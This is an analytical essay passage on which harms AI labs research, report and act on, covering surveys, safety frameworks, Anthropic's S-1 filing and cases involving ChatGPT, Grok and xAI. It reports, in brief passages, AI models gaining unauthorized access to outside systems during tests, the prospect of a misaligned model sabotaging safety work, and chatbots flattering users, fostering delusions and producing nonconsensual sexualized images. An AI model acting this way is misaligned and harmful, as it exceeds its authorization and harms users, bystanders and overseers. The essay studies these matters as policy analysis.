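AI labs don't publish what they spend on preventing each kind of harm, so nobody can yet repeat for a lab the calculation Shapira and Zingales made for DuPont. Labs do publish research papers, test results and safety frameworks. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also had to list its risks for investors because it planned to sell shares to the public. These documents show which harms labs are willing to discuss, but not how much they do about them.

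### What researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability, with help from a language model.

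Computer science papers often have dozens of authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities produced 3,578.

The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "hallucinations". About 67 corporate papers matched, or 4 percent, compared with 217 academic papers, or 6 percent. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, but by this count universities neglect them almost as much. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16 percent compared with 12 percent.

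The companies and universities differ more in which risks they study. Dividing each count by the group's total output gives the number of papers per 1,000:

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 5 | 4 |
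| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation, spam and phishing only a third as often. The payment view predicts this pattern, because hallucinations and coding errors usually hurt the customer who relied on them, while misinformation, spam and phishing mostly hurt people who aren't customers. But the samples are small, with 24 corporate papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation, and the gap in medicine may exist only because universities have hospitals.

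Such counts can be misleading, as the copyright figures show. AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so on the payment view they should have cared a great deal about copyright, yet they published only about two papers on it. A company being sued has good reason to work on a problem without publishing. The keyword search is also crude. Only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical papers also counted as safety research, so many of them probably describe useful applications rather than harms.

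Companies and universities both mostly study models before release. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15 to 35 percent of the papers on testing deal in any depth with models in use, with little difference between the two. None of the papers on how models influence behavior covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots. Universities are limited because they can't see how people use the models, but companies hold those records. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Their counts can't separate the two causes, because either would lead a company to study models in isolation.

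Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 percent mentioned harm to people in at least one sentence. Eight papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 94 percent relied on automated metrics, about 1 percent studied people, and fewer than 1 percent drew on systems in use.

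Several of these results follow partly from the definitions:

- **Harm to people.** A paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" did not count as mentioning harm to people. Research on stopping a model from helping someone make a pathogen could therefore fall among the other 89 percent. Silva and Oduro report that 78 percent of ethics papers mention harm to people, but they had defined ethics as the study of such harm.
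- **Black communities.** Because Silva and Oduro assigned most work on social bias to ethics, most papers likely to name Black communities were never candidates for the safety category.

Silva and Oduro's evidence from the 254 papers that focused on race is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how they divided safety from ethics. Only three of these papers described racial harm in safety terms, and 55 percent of them appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 percent of all the papers.

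Definitions are less likely to explain the small number of safety papers on catastrophic dangers (28 of the 2,182), because Silva and Oduro modeled their definition of safety on the labs' own frameworks. That small number is evidence against a simple version of the size view, at least for conference research. But the survey covers the whole field, including university researchers, so it can't show what the labs chose to study. The absence of Black communities would be stronger evidence about standing if safety papers often named other groups, such as children or retirees. If the papers name almost nobody, the neglect isn't specific to Black communities.

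### What labs test and report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 model release reports by developers on seven social impacts. For each impact, a report got 0 if it mentioned no evaluation, 1 if it said only vaguely that the developer checks for a problem, 2 if it gave a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to make sense of the result. The researchers scored 248 later sources the same way, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

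Part of that gap comes from how the material was selected. Each release report was scored on all seven impacts, whether or not the developer had tested them. Outside studies were found by searching for those same topics, so a study of bias was unlikely to score zero on bias. Comparing one impact with another is fairer. The table below gives average scores for four large developers, excluding the seventh category, a model's financial cost.

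| Impact | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, violent or otherwise sensitive content | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Environmental cost | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

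Developers report most on what a model says to its users and least on harms to people who never see the output, except for Meta's environmental figures. Only 8 percent of all release reports covered the people who label training data or moderate content. Reuel and colleagues accept that these gaps in reporting exist partly because there are few reliable methods for measuring labor conditions and privacy.

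The same excuse doesn't work for environmental costs, because developers used to report them. The average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Those quarters had only 4 and 11 models, but the decline also appears within individual companies. The trend for bias is less clear, because the average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the next. Meta reported detailed bias results for Llama 2 but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

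Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One at a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a touchy subject and said companies report nothing on it because they don't want to look bad. A third said companies concentrate on toxic content because it is already part of how they manage corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance threaten their reputation less.

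This is the most direct evidence for the payment view in any of the documents, because people inside the industry are describing their own reasons. But it comes from ten volunteers, and one of them offered a different explanation, that sensitive content is easier to define and measure. The payment view also doesn't easily explain why nonprofit developers, which have no shareholders to please, had the same average score at release as industry, 0.56. Nonprofits did report more on environmental impacts, and one interviewee suspected that they lacked the resources to test more widely.

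Outsiders rarely check any of this before a model's release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports that labs publish with their models. The developers ran 68 percent of these evaluations themselves. Different developers cite the same few outside organizations, and in some cases the developers fund them. Most of the other funding comes from a few philanthropic and government sources.

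These organizations' specialties affect which harms they look for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the few private evaluators, and notes that they often focus on particular risks. Reuel and colleagues left joint reports by such groups out of their sample because the reports dealt with subjects like biosecurity. So the outsiders whom labs let test models before release mainly look for catastrophic dangers, while the university researchers who test for bias usually have to wait until the model is on sale, when their findings may embarrass the lab but come too late to delay the release.

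### Safeguards by language and dialect

Safeguards can fail speakers of less common languages and dialects in opposite ways. Bengio and colleagues reported that harmful requests in rare languages can get through. For speakers of African American English, filters have more often treated harmless speech as offensive.

Silva and Oduro found studies of dialect dating from 2020 to 2025. The early ones examined filters for toxic language and hate speech, a 2021 paper examined training that makes a model less toxic, and the most recent examined alignment training. Safety measures have therefore caused harm across several generations of methods, although the 2025 result may not hold for every model now on sale. Silva and Oduro also cite a 2024 study in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models judged people more harshly when they wrote in African American English, even though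 the text did not mention their race. For instance, the models matched them with less prestigious jobs.

Few developers publish enough for users to learn how well a new model works for them. Reuel and colleagues scored developers on their reporting of unequal performance and gave AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and the Chinese company Z.ai zero. The highest scores went to BigScience, a volunteer project that built a multilingual model (2.33), and Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses (2.0). A developer that promotes its model as multilingual has an obvious reason to show how well it works in each language.

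Outside researchers also leave gaps, since they mostly test popular models from the United States and China. One interviewee remarked that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation. A speaker of a rare language who uses a little-known model may have no evaluation results from the developer or anyone else.

### What labs promise to act on

A safety framework matters more than a research paper because it can stop a release. According to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI itself. A separate compliance framework covers other dangers. OpenAI set out the criteria in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and has since extended its controls to research and internal use. Google DeepMind published the third version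 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| Lab | Dangers covered | Meaning of "severe" or "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up its own improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | The three thresholds above; the compliance framework adds cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation | In the first version of the policy (2023), devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars |
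| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control | Harm on a "severe" scale, without a figure |

A threshold of thousands of deaths measures size and counts anyone's death, so the size view explains these lists well. A dollar threshold is less neutral, because the same cyberattack causes larger dollar losses where property is worth more and incomes are higher. The $200 billion threshold is also very high. Losses from AI-related scams in the FBI's 2025 complaints would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach it.

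OpenAI's other criteria exclude more harms than the threshold does. To qualify, a danger must be measurable, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Employers discriminated long before language models existed, so discrimination doesn't count as new even if a model makes it far more common. The gradual loss of a skill isn't immediate. Each criterion is defensible as a way to leave harms to whoever is better placed to prevent them, but together they exclude most dispersed harms, whatever their total size.

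Two of the labs include harmful manipulation, which is an exception. Manipulation at scale could shift the beliefs of millions of people, few of whom would know it and none of whom could sue. The payment view doesn't easily explain why a lab would add safeguards against it, unless the lab fears how legislators would respond. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in 2025 and left it to its usage rules.

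NVIDIA and Cohere, the two exceptions mentioned earlier, include discrimination in their frameworks. NVIDIA's ethics review is mandatory, which shows that a framework can use discrimination as a trigger before researchers agree on a perfect measure. Cohere's reporting gives its promise some support. Cohere scored 1.83 on bias, second only to Google among the 16 developers in the published sample, and also ranked second on unequal performance. Companies that buy models for hiring or lending have to obey discrimination law, so a supplier to businesses could have a commercial reason to address discrimination. That would fit the payment view better than the idea that Cohere's staff have a different conception of the human being.

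Promises of outside testing have the same limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 25 percent for its commitment to have third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI promised to work with outsiders only on the categories it tracks, if it decided that a release needed deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". The commitment gives researchers no way to insist on an early test for bias.

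### What Anthropic warned investors about

Before selling shares to the American public, companies must describe the risks to investors in a filing called an S-1. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The passages discussed here come from the October version, though Anthropic had filed a third amendment by November 17.

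Many of the risks fall on Anthropic itself. It could run short of computing power, lose one of the few customers that supply much of its revenue, or suffer from its dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work. Press accounts of the filing present customers mainly as people who might take their business elsewhere.

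Anthropic mentions harm to bystanders more often than one might expect in a financial document. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them had accessed an individual's personal information. It warned of phishing, attacks on infrastructure, surveillance by authoritarian governments and the concentration of wealth and power. It also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

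The filing presents these harms as risks to Anthropic. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage that lists safety incidents, regulation, damage to the company's reputation and harm to its business as possible consequences if safety measures fall behind the technology. The passage on data centers acknowledges public controversy over land, water and electricity, and the risk it describes for Anthropic is that regulators might impose new requirements or charges.

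Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects to this way of counting in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He compares the S-1 with a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam, that records who was harmed by each. The filing omits people such as someone in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms to people other than investors.

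The obvious reply is that an S-1 exists to inform investors. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the rules make companies set out risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. Long lists of risks are also normal, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. On this view, the filing lists only costs to Anthropic because of its purpose. Some of Chakravorti's examples also have little to do with Anthropic, such as the Kenyan worker's case, which concerned OpenAI.

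The reply is right that the S-1's framing is not evidence of bias, since even a public-spirited company would have had to write about harm in these terms. But this doesn't refute Chakravorti's proposal, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct". Anthropic gives investors 93 pages on what could happen to them but provides no equivalent for the other group. According to Chakravorti, its existing reports on its public benefit describe efforts more than results.

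The length of the section also doesn't measure how seriously the company takes any one danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI's risks could be used against it in court, which gives it a reason to say less.

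The filing is more useful as a list of harms for which Anthropic thinks φ, the share of a harm's cost that it would bear, is above zero. The list includes catastrophe, because Anthropic expects that a serious incident well short of extinction, even one caused by a rival's model, could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A self-interested company with the same expectations would do some work on catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's work on it doesn't prove concern for strangers. The list also includes data centers, yet Anthropic scored zero for reporting environmental impact in the study by Reuel and colleagues. A lab that expects a harm to cost it money may respond by preventing the harm or by publishing less about it.

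### Which view the coverage fits

The payment view best fits the coverage of everyday harms. Companies publish relatively more on errors that annoy customers than on deception that hurts outsiders, and interviewees said that tests need a commercial or legal reason. Environmental reporting declined while data centers were growing, which is especially hard to explain under the size view.

The frameworks fit the size view better. Labs set thresholds in deaths and dollars for disasters that would exceed anything they could pay, and at least two included a form of manipulation that its victims could never trace. But a lab that followed size alone would also promise to act on smaller harms that cost little to prevent, and a filter that misreads a common dialect seems to be one. The best evidence for the standing view is the lack of any trigger for harm to speakers of African American English. They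 buy the same product as their neighbors, so differences between customers can't easily explain the omission. Politics may connect the two explanations. If companies play down bias because the political climate has changed, as one interviewee said, then the victims' standing matters because it affects what a company gains or loses by helping or ignoring them.

This evidence covers only what labs publish. A count of papers would miss OpenAI's costly monitoring system, and a lab that ran thousands of unpublished tests for bias would look the same as one that ran none. The documents also provide almost no evidence for or against the attention view, because they don't record what a lab did after a particular victim became known.

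## How AI labs have responded to different victims

Lawsuits, news reports and company announcements show how labs responded to victims in a few well-documented cases. The table sorts these cases by legal exposure (how easily victims or governments could make the lab pay) and by how much public attention the victims received.

| | More visible victims | Less visible victims |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher legal exposure** | Chatbot users who killed themselves or became delusional | Authors whose books labs copied without permission |
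| **Lower legal exposure** | People in sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok | Data workers in Kenya; residents near gas turbines in Memphis |

The labels are relative, because all of these harms made the news. Victims of voice-cloning scams would belong in the bottom right, but if no one has traced a loss to a lab, there is no record of how that lab responded to it.

### Suicides and delusions among chatbot users

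In March 2023 a Belgian widow alleged that her husband had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot on Chai, a small company's app. OpenAI had already started training its models not to give instructions for self-harm, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The first American lawsuit over such a death came in October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

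OpenAI received its own warnings in March 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed they were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The newsletter *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that a woman complained to the Federal Trade Commission the same month about her son's "delusional breakdown".

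Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. According to Arshad (2025), *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, they also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company's software detected the danger but no person acted on it.

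These allegations are unproven, and OpenAI disputes them. It argued in a court filing that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also cited Adam's statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Both sides could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, but did not say this had happened with Adam.

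The order of events matters for judging what moved the company.

| Date | Pressure | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Emails to executives; complaints that ChatGPT flatters users | Withdraws an update that made the model too agreeable |
| May 2025 | Judge lets the Character.AI case proceed | |
| August 4, 2025 | News reports about delusional users | Adds reminders to take breaks |
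| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | Announces plans for parental controls |
| September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify to Congress | Introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | | Reports retraining its model and adds new safety tests |
| May 2026 | Court has coordinated twelve cases | Lets adults name a contact to alert in a crisis |
| August 2026 | Meta settles claims over teenagers' use of social media | Launches a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |
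| October 2026 | Eight states sue | |

Some of these changes came before any suit against OpenAI. OpenAI announced the break reminders in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), three weeks before the Raines sued. In the same piece, it admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependence, and it described work with more than 90 physicians. But the ruling against Character.AI had already shown that a court might take such claims seriously, so the earlier changes could still have been a response to legal risk.

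The deaths affected at least the timing of OpenAI's response. OpenAI wrote on August 26 that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it speak sooner. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. It described this work as already under way and set out a plan for the next 120 days.

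### How many users were in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that no outsider could have produced. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

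The figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, and talking to ChatGPT may have helped some of them. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15 percent. By contrast, the *New York Times* investigation could find only the cases that somebody told its reporters about. It found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died, according to The Decoder.

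OpenAI's test results suggest how much its earlier neglect of some harms mattered. On deliberately difficult conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 77 percent of the time when the subject was suicide or self-harm, which the company had long tested for. The rate was 50 percent for emotional reliance and 27 percent for delusions and other severe symptoms, neither of which had been part of the standard tests. After retraining, the rates were 91, 97 and 92 percent, respectively. The three sets of conversations may not have been equally hard, and clinicians judging the answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Still, the biggest gains came on the harms that OpenAI had not routinely tested for, which suggests that they were not especially hard to reduce.

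The work on delusions is also some of the better evidence for the attention view. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025 and reported progress in October. The main group of lawsuits over delusions did not come until November, after months of press coverage, though OpenAI may have expected them.

### The suits by eight states

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court had coordinated twelve of the cases against OpenAI by February 2026. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court and said that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more cases. OpenAI introduced the alert for adults that May in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

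Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main allegation is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and collected children's data without proper consent. Texas has since filed a similar suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

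Private plaintiffs sued in the same week. One case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts this, OpenAI could not argue, as it did in the Raine case, that the user was already at risk before using the chatbot.

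Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the states' allegations may all concern events before OpenAI introduced its teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the system automatically applies stronger protections when it estimates that a user is under 18. The states doubt that this made ChatGPT much safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the protections did not work as intended. The launch came in the same month that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about teenagers' use of its platforms, so OpenAI had a recent example of how much such claims could cost.

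The states also complain about OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems. Those companies were bystanders, but the states are suing mainly under laws that protect consumers from deception. These laws may therefore give a lab some reason to protect outsiders too, if the lab has told its customers that its products are safe for everyone.

### When a chatbot user harms someone else

ChatGPT users have also killed other people. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had discussed his paranoid beliefs with ChatGPT, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

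In these cases, the company and the product are the same but the victims differ, and the results only partly fit the payment view. By August 2025, OpenAI had a team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and it could report imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not report users who threatened only themselves, citing their privacy. Its strictest intervention therefore protected bystanders, but most of the new features that followed the lawsuits, including parental controls and the trusted contact, were for users.

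### Authors and business customers

Copyright holders are bystanders with the legal resources to sue AI labs. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. The use of pirated books became widely known in August 2023, when *The Atlantic* described a collection that several developers had used for training. Authors were already suing OpenAI and Meta, and music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics that October.

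Anthropic started looking for a lawful supply of books before three authors sued it in August 2024. In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, and it later bought and scanned millions of printed books. The company had lost enthusiasm for pirated copies for "legal reasons", according to a judge's ruling in June 2025. The judge held that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

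In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy its pirated copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the copying was willful. For that many books, a jury could have awarded from $360 million to $72 billion, so settling avoided a small chance of ruin.

An author who lost one $20 sale received $3,000, or 150 times the loss, before sharing it with a publisher and lawyers. Measured against lost sales alone, φ was far above 1. Many writers are more afraid that models trained on their books will compete with them, but the settlement paid nothing for that harm because the judge had ruled that the training was lawful. A bystander's protection can therefore range from excessive to absent across the different injuries that one act causes.

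The labs' business customers got protection sooner. In the fall of 2023, Google and OpenAI followed Microsoft in promising to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over the models' output, and Anthropic made a similar promise that took effect in January 2024. Under such a promise, called an indemnity, the lab pays the customer's legal costs and damages, usually on condition that the customer did not disable the safeguards or set out to infringe. OpenAI's offer covered its business version of ChatGPT and its service for developers, but not free users of ChatGPT.

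Anthropic promised in writing to indemnify its customers about 20 months before it reached a settlement with authors. That order fits the payment view closely. Companies were reluctant to buy a product that might get them sued, so indemnities helped labs make sales. Labs didn't need to offer authors anything to make those sales.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that X users were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress them. Grok often complied by posting an altered picture of the woman in underwear or a bikini. In August *The Verge* found that a new xAI tool produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without an explicit request. The practice of making sexualized images of women with xAI's tools grew even though few people attract more attention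 than Swift.

Using Grok to make sexualized images of people became widespread in late December, soon after X made it easier to edit other people's pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at users' requests, so the total may include images that nobody objected to. Most of the people shown were women.

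xAI acted quickly once governments did. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office criticized for turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced one on January 14. That day X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else. When Reuters journalists tested Grok later that month, it still produced sexualized pictures in response to most of their requests, even when they said that the person had not consented.

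xAI's legal exposure was probably low for most of 2025, at least in the United States. A federal law signed that May required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint, but gave them a year to prepare. A woman whose picture had spread on X would have had to pay for a lawsuit she might not win. In Britain, however, the regulator could fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and the European Union could fine it up to 6 percent. The victims could also tell which product had made the pictures more easily than scam victims can, because Grok often posted them publicly under its own name. By mid-January 2026, the case belonged in the top row of the table.

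The case is more useful because it moved between rows. The harm was public for eight months while punishment was a remote prospect, and xAI made its main changes within days of the first bans and investigations. Technical difficulty can't explain the whole delay, because the company found a partial fix in less than a week. But publicity rose at the same time as the legal threat, and regulators might have done nothing without that publicity.

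### Data workers in Kenya

To build a filter for toxic text, OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama from November 2021 to have workers in Kenya read and label examples, including descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. *Time* reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also had to cover other costs. Several workers described lasting psychological damage.

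The filter protected ChatGPT's users from the material that hurt the people who labeled it. A safety measure can therefore move harm from customers to outsiders with less power, and a lab that counted only what its users saw would record the improvement but miss the harm to the labelers.

OpenAI responded that it took contractors' mental health seriously and that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling. By then little could change for these workers, because Sama had ended the contract in early 2022, months ahead of schedule. Four of them took their complaint to Kenya's parliament in July 2023. Other Sama workers, who had moderated content for Facebook, went to court. Outsourcing their jobs to Sama had reduced Meta's legal exposure, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could still sue Meta in Kenya.

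The case shows that a news story alone may do little. *Time*'s report was widely read, but most of the workers in it were anonymous, they lived far from OpenAI's customers, and none could boycott a product. Their low standing and lack of legal leverage both predict a weak response.

### Residents near xAI's turbines

In 2024 xAI opened a data center in southwest Memphis, near mostly Black neighborhoods with a long history of industrial pollution. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, complained publicly in August 2024 that the turbines had no air permits. xAI and the county health department said that turbines on site for less than a year did not need permits.

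xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. That spring, the law center published aerial images that showed 35 on the site. In June the NAACP, the civil rights organization, gave formal notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce pollution limits. In July the county granted the permit for 15 turbines and required pollution controls. xAI meanwhile installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, and in February 2026 the NAACP gave notice of a suit over those as well.

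The turbines' effect on health is disputed. Air tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the law center objected that the tests had left out ozone. The area also has several other large polluters, so residents would struggle to show that one company's turbines had caused a particular case of asthma.

As with Grok, xAI's legal exposure was higher than it first appears. Air pollution law requires proof only that the company broke the rules, not that anyone fell ill, and the residents had found an organization able to sue, so they were better protected than one would expect from their income alone. This also fits the finding from hazardous waste sites that organized communities can impose costs on a polluter. Even so, xAI kept running turbines during the dispute, perhaps because months without power would have cost it more than any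 likely penalty.

### What a comparison of cases can support

The gap between the first report and the first substantial change varied less than the table's four cells might suggest.

| Victims | First clear warning | First substantial change | Delay | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months | News reports and the Character.AI ruling |
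| Authors | August 2023 | February 2024 | 6 months | Suits against Anthropic and other developers |
| People in Grok images | May 2025 | January 2026 | 8 months | National bans and investigations |
| Memphis residents | August 2024 | July 2025 | 11 months | Notice of a lawsuit |
| Kenyan data workers | January 2023 | None for these workers | – | – |

In each case where a lab made a substantial change, a legal threat to that lab or a similar company came first. Publicity without such a threat led to much less change, as with Swift's pictures and the *Time* report. This supports the payment view, although the early work on delusions and the review of violent threats suggest that fear of paying was not OpenAI's only motive.

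The delays are weak evidence because they depend on which event counts as a change. For ChatGPT, the delay is one month if it ends when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, and six months if it ends with parental controls. For the authors, it would be more than two years if it ended with the promise to destroy the pirated files. Someone could choose the dates that support the view they prefer.

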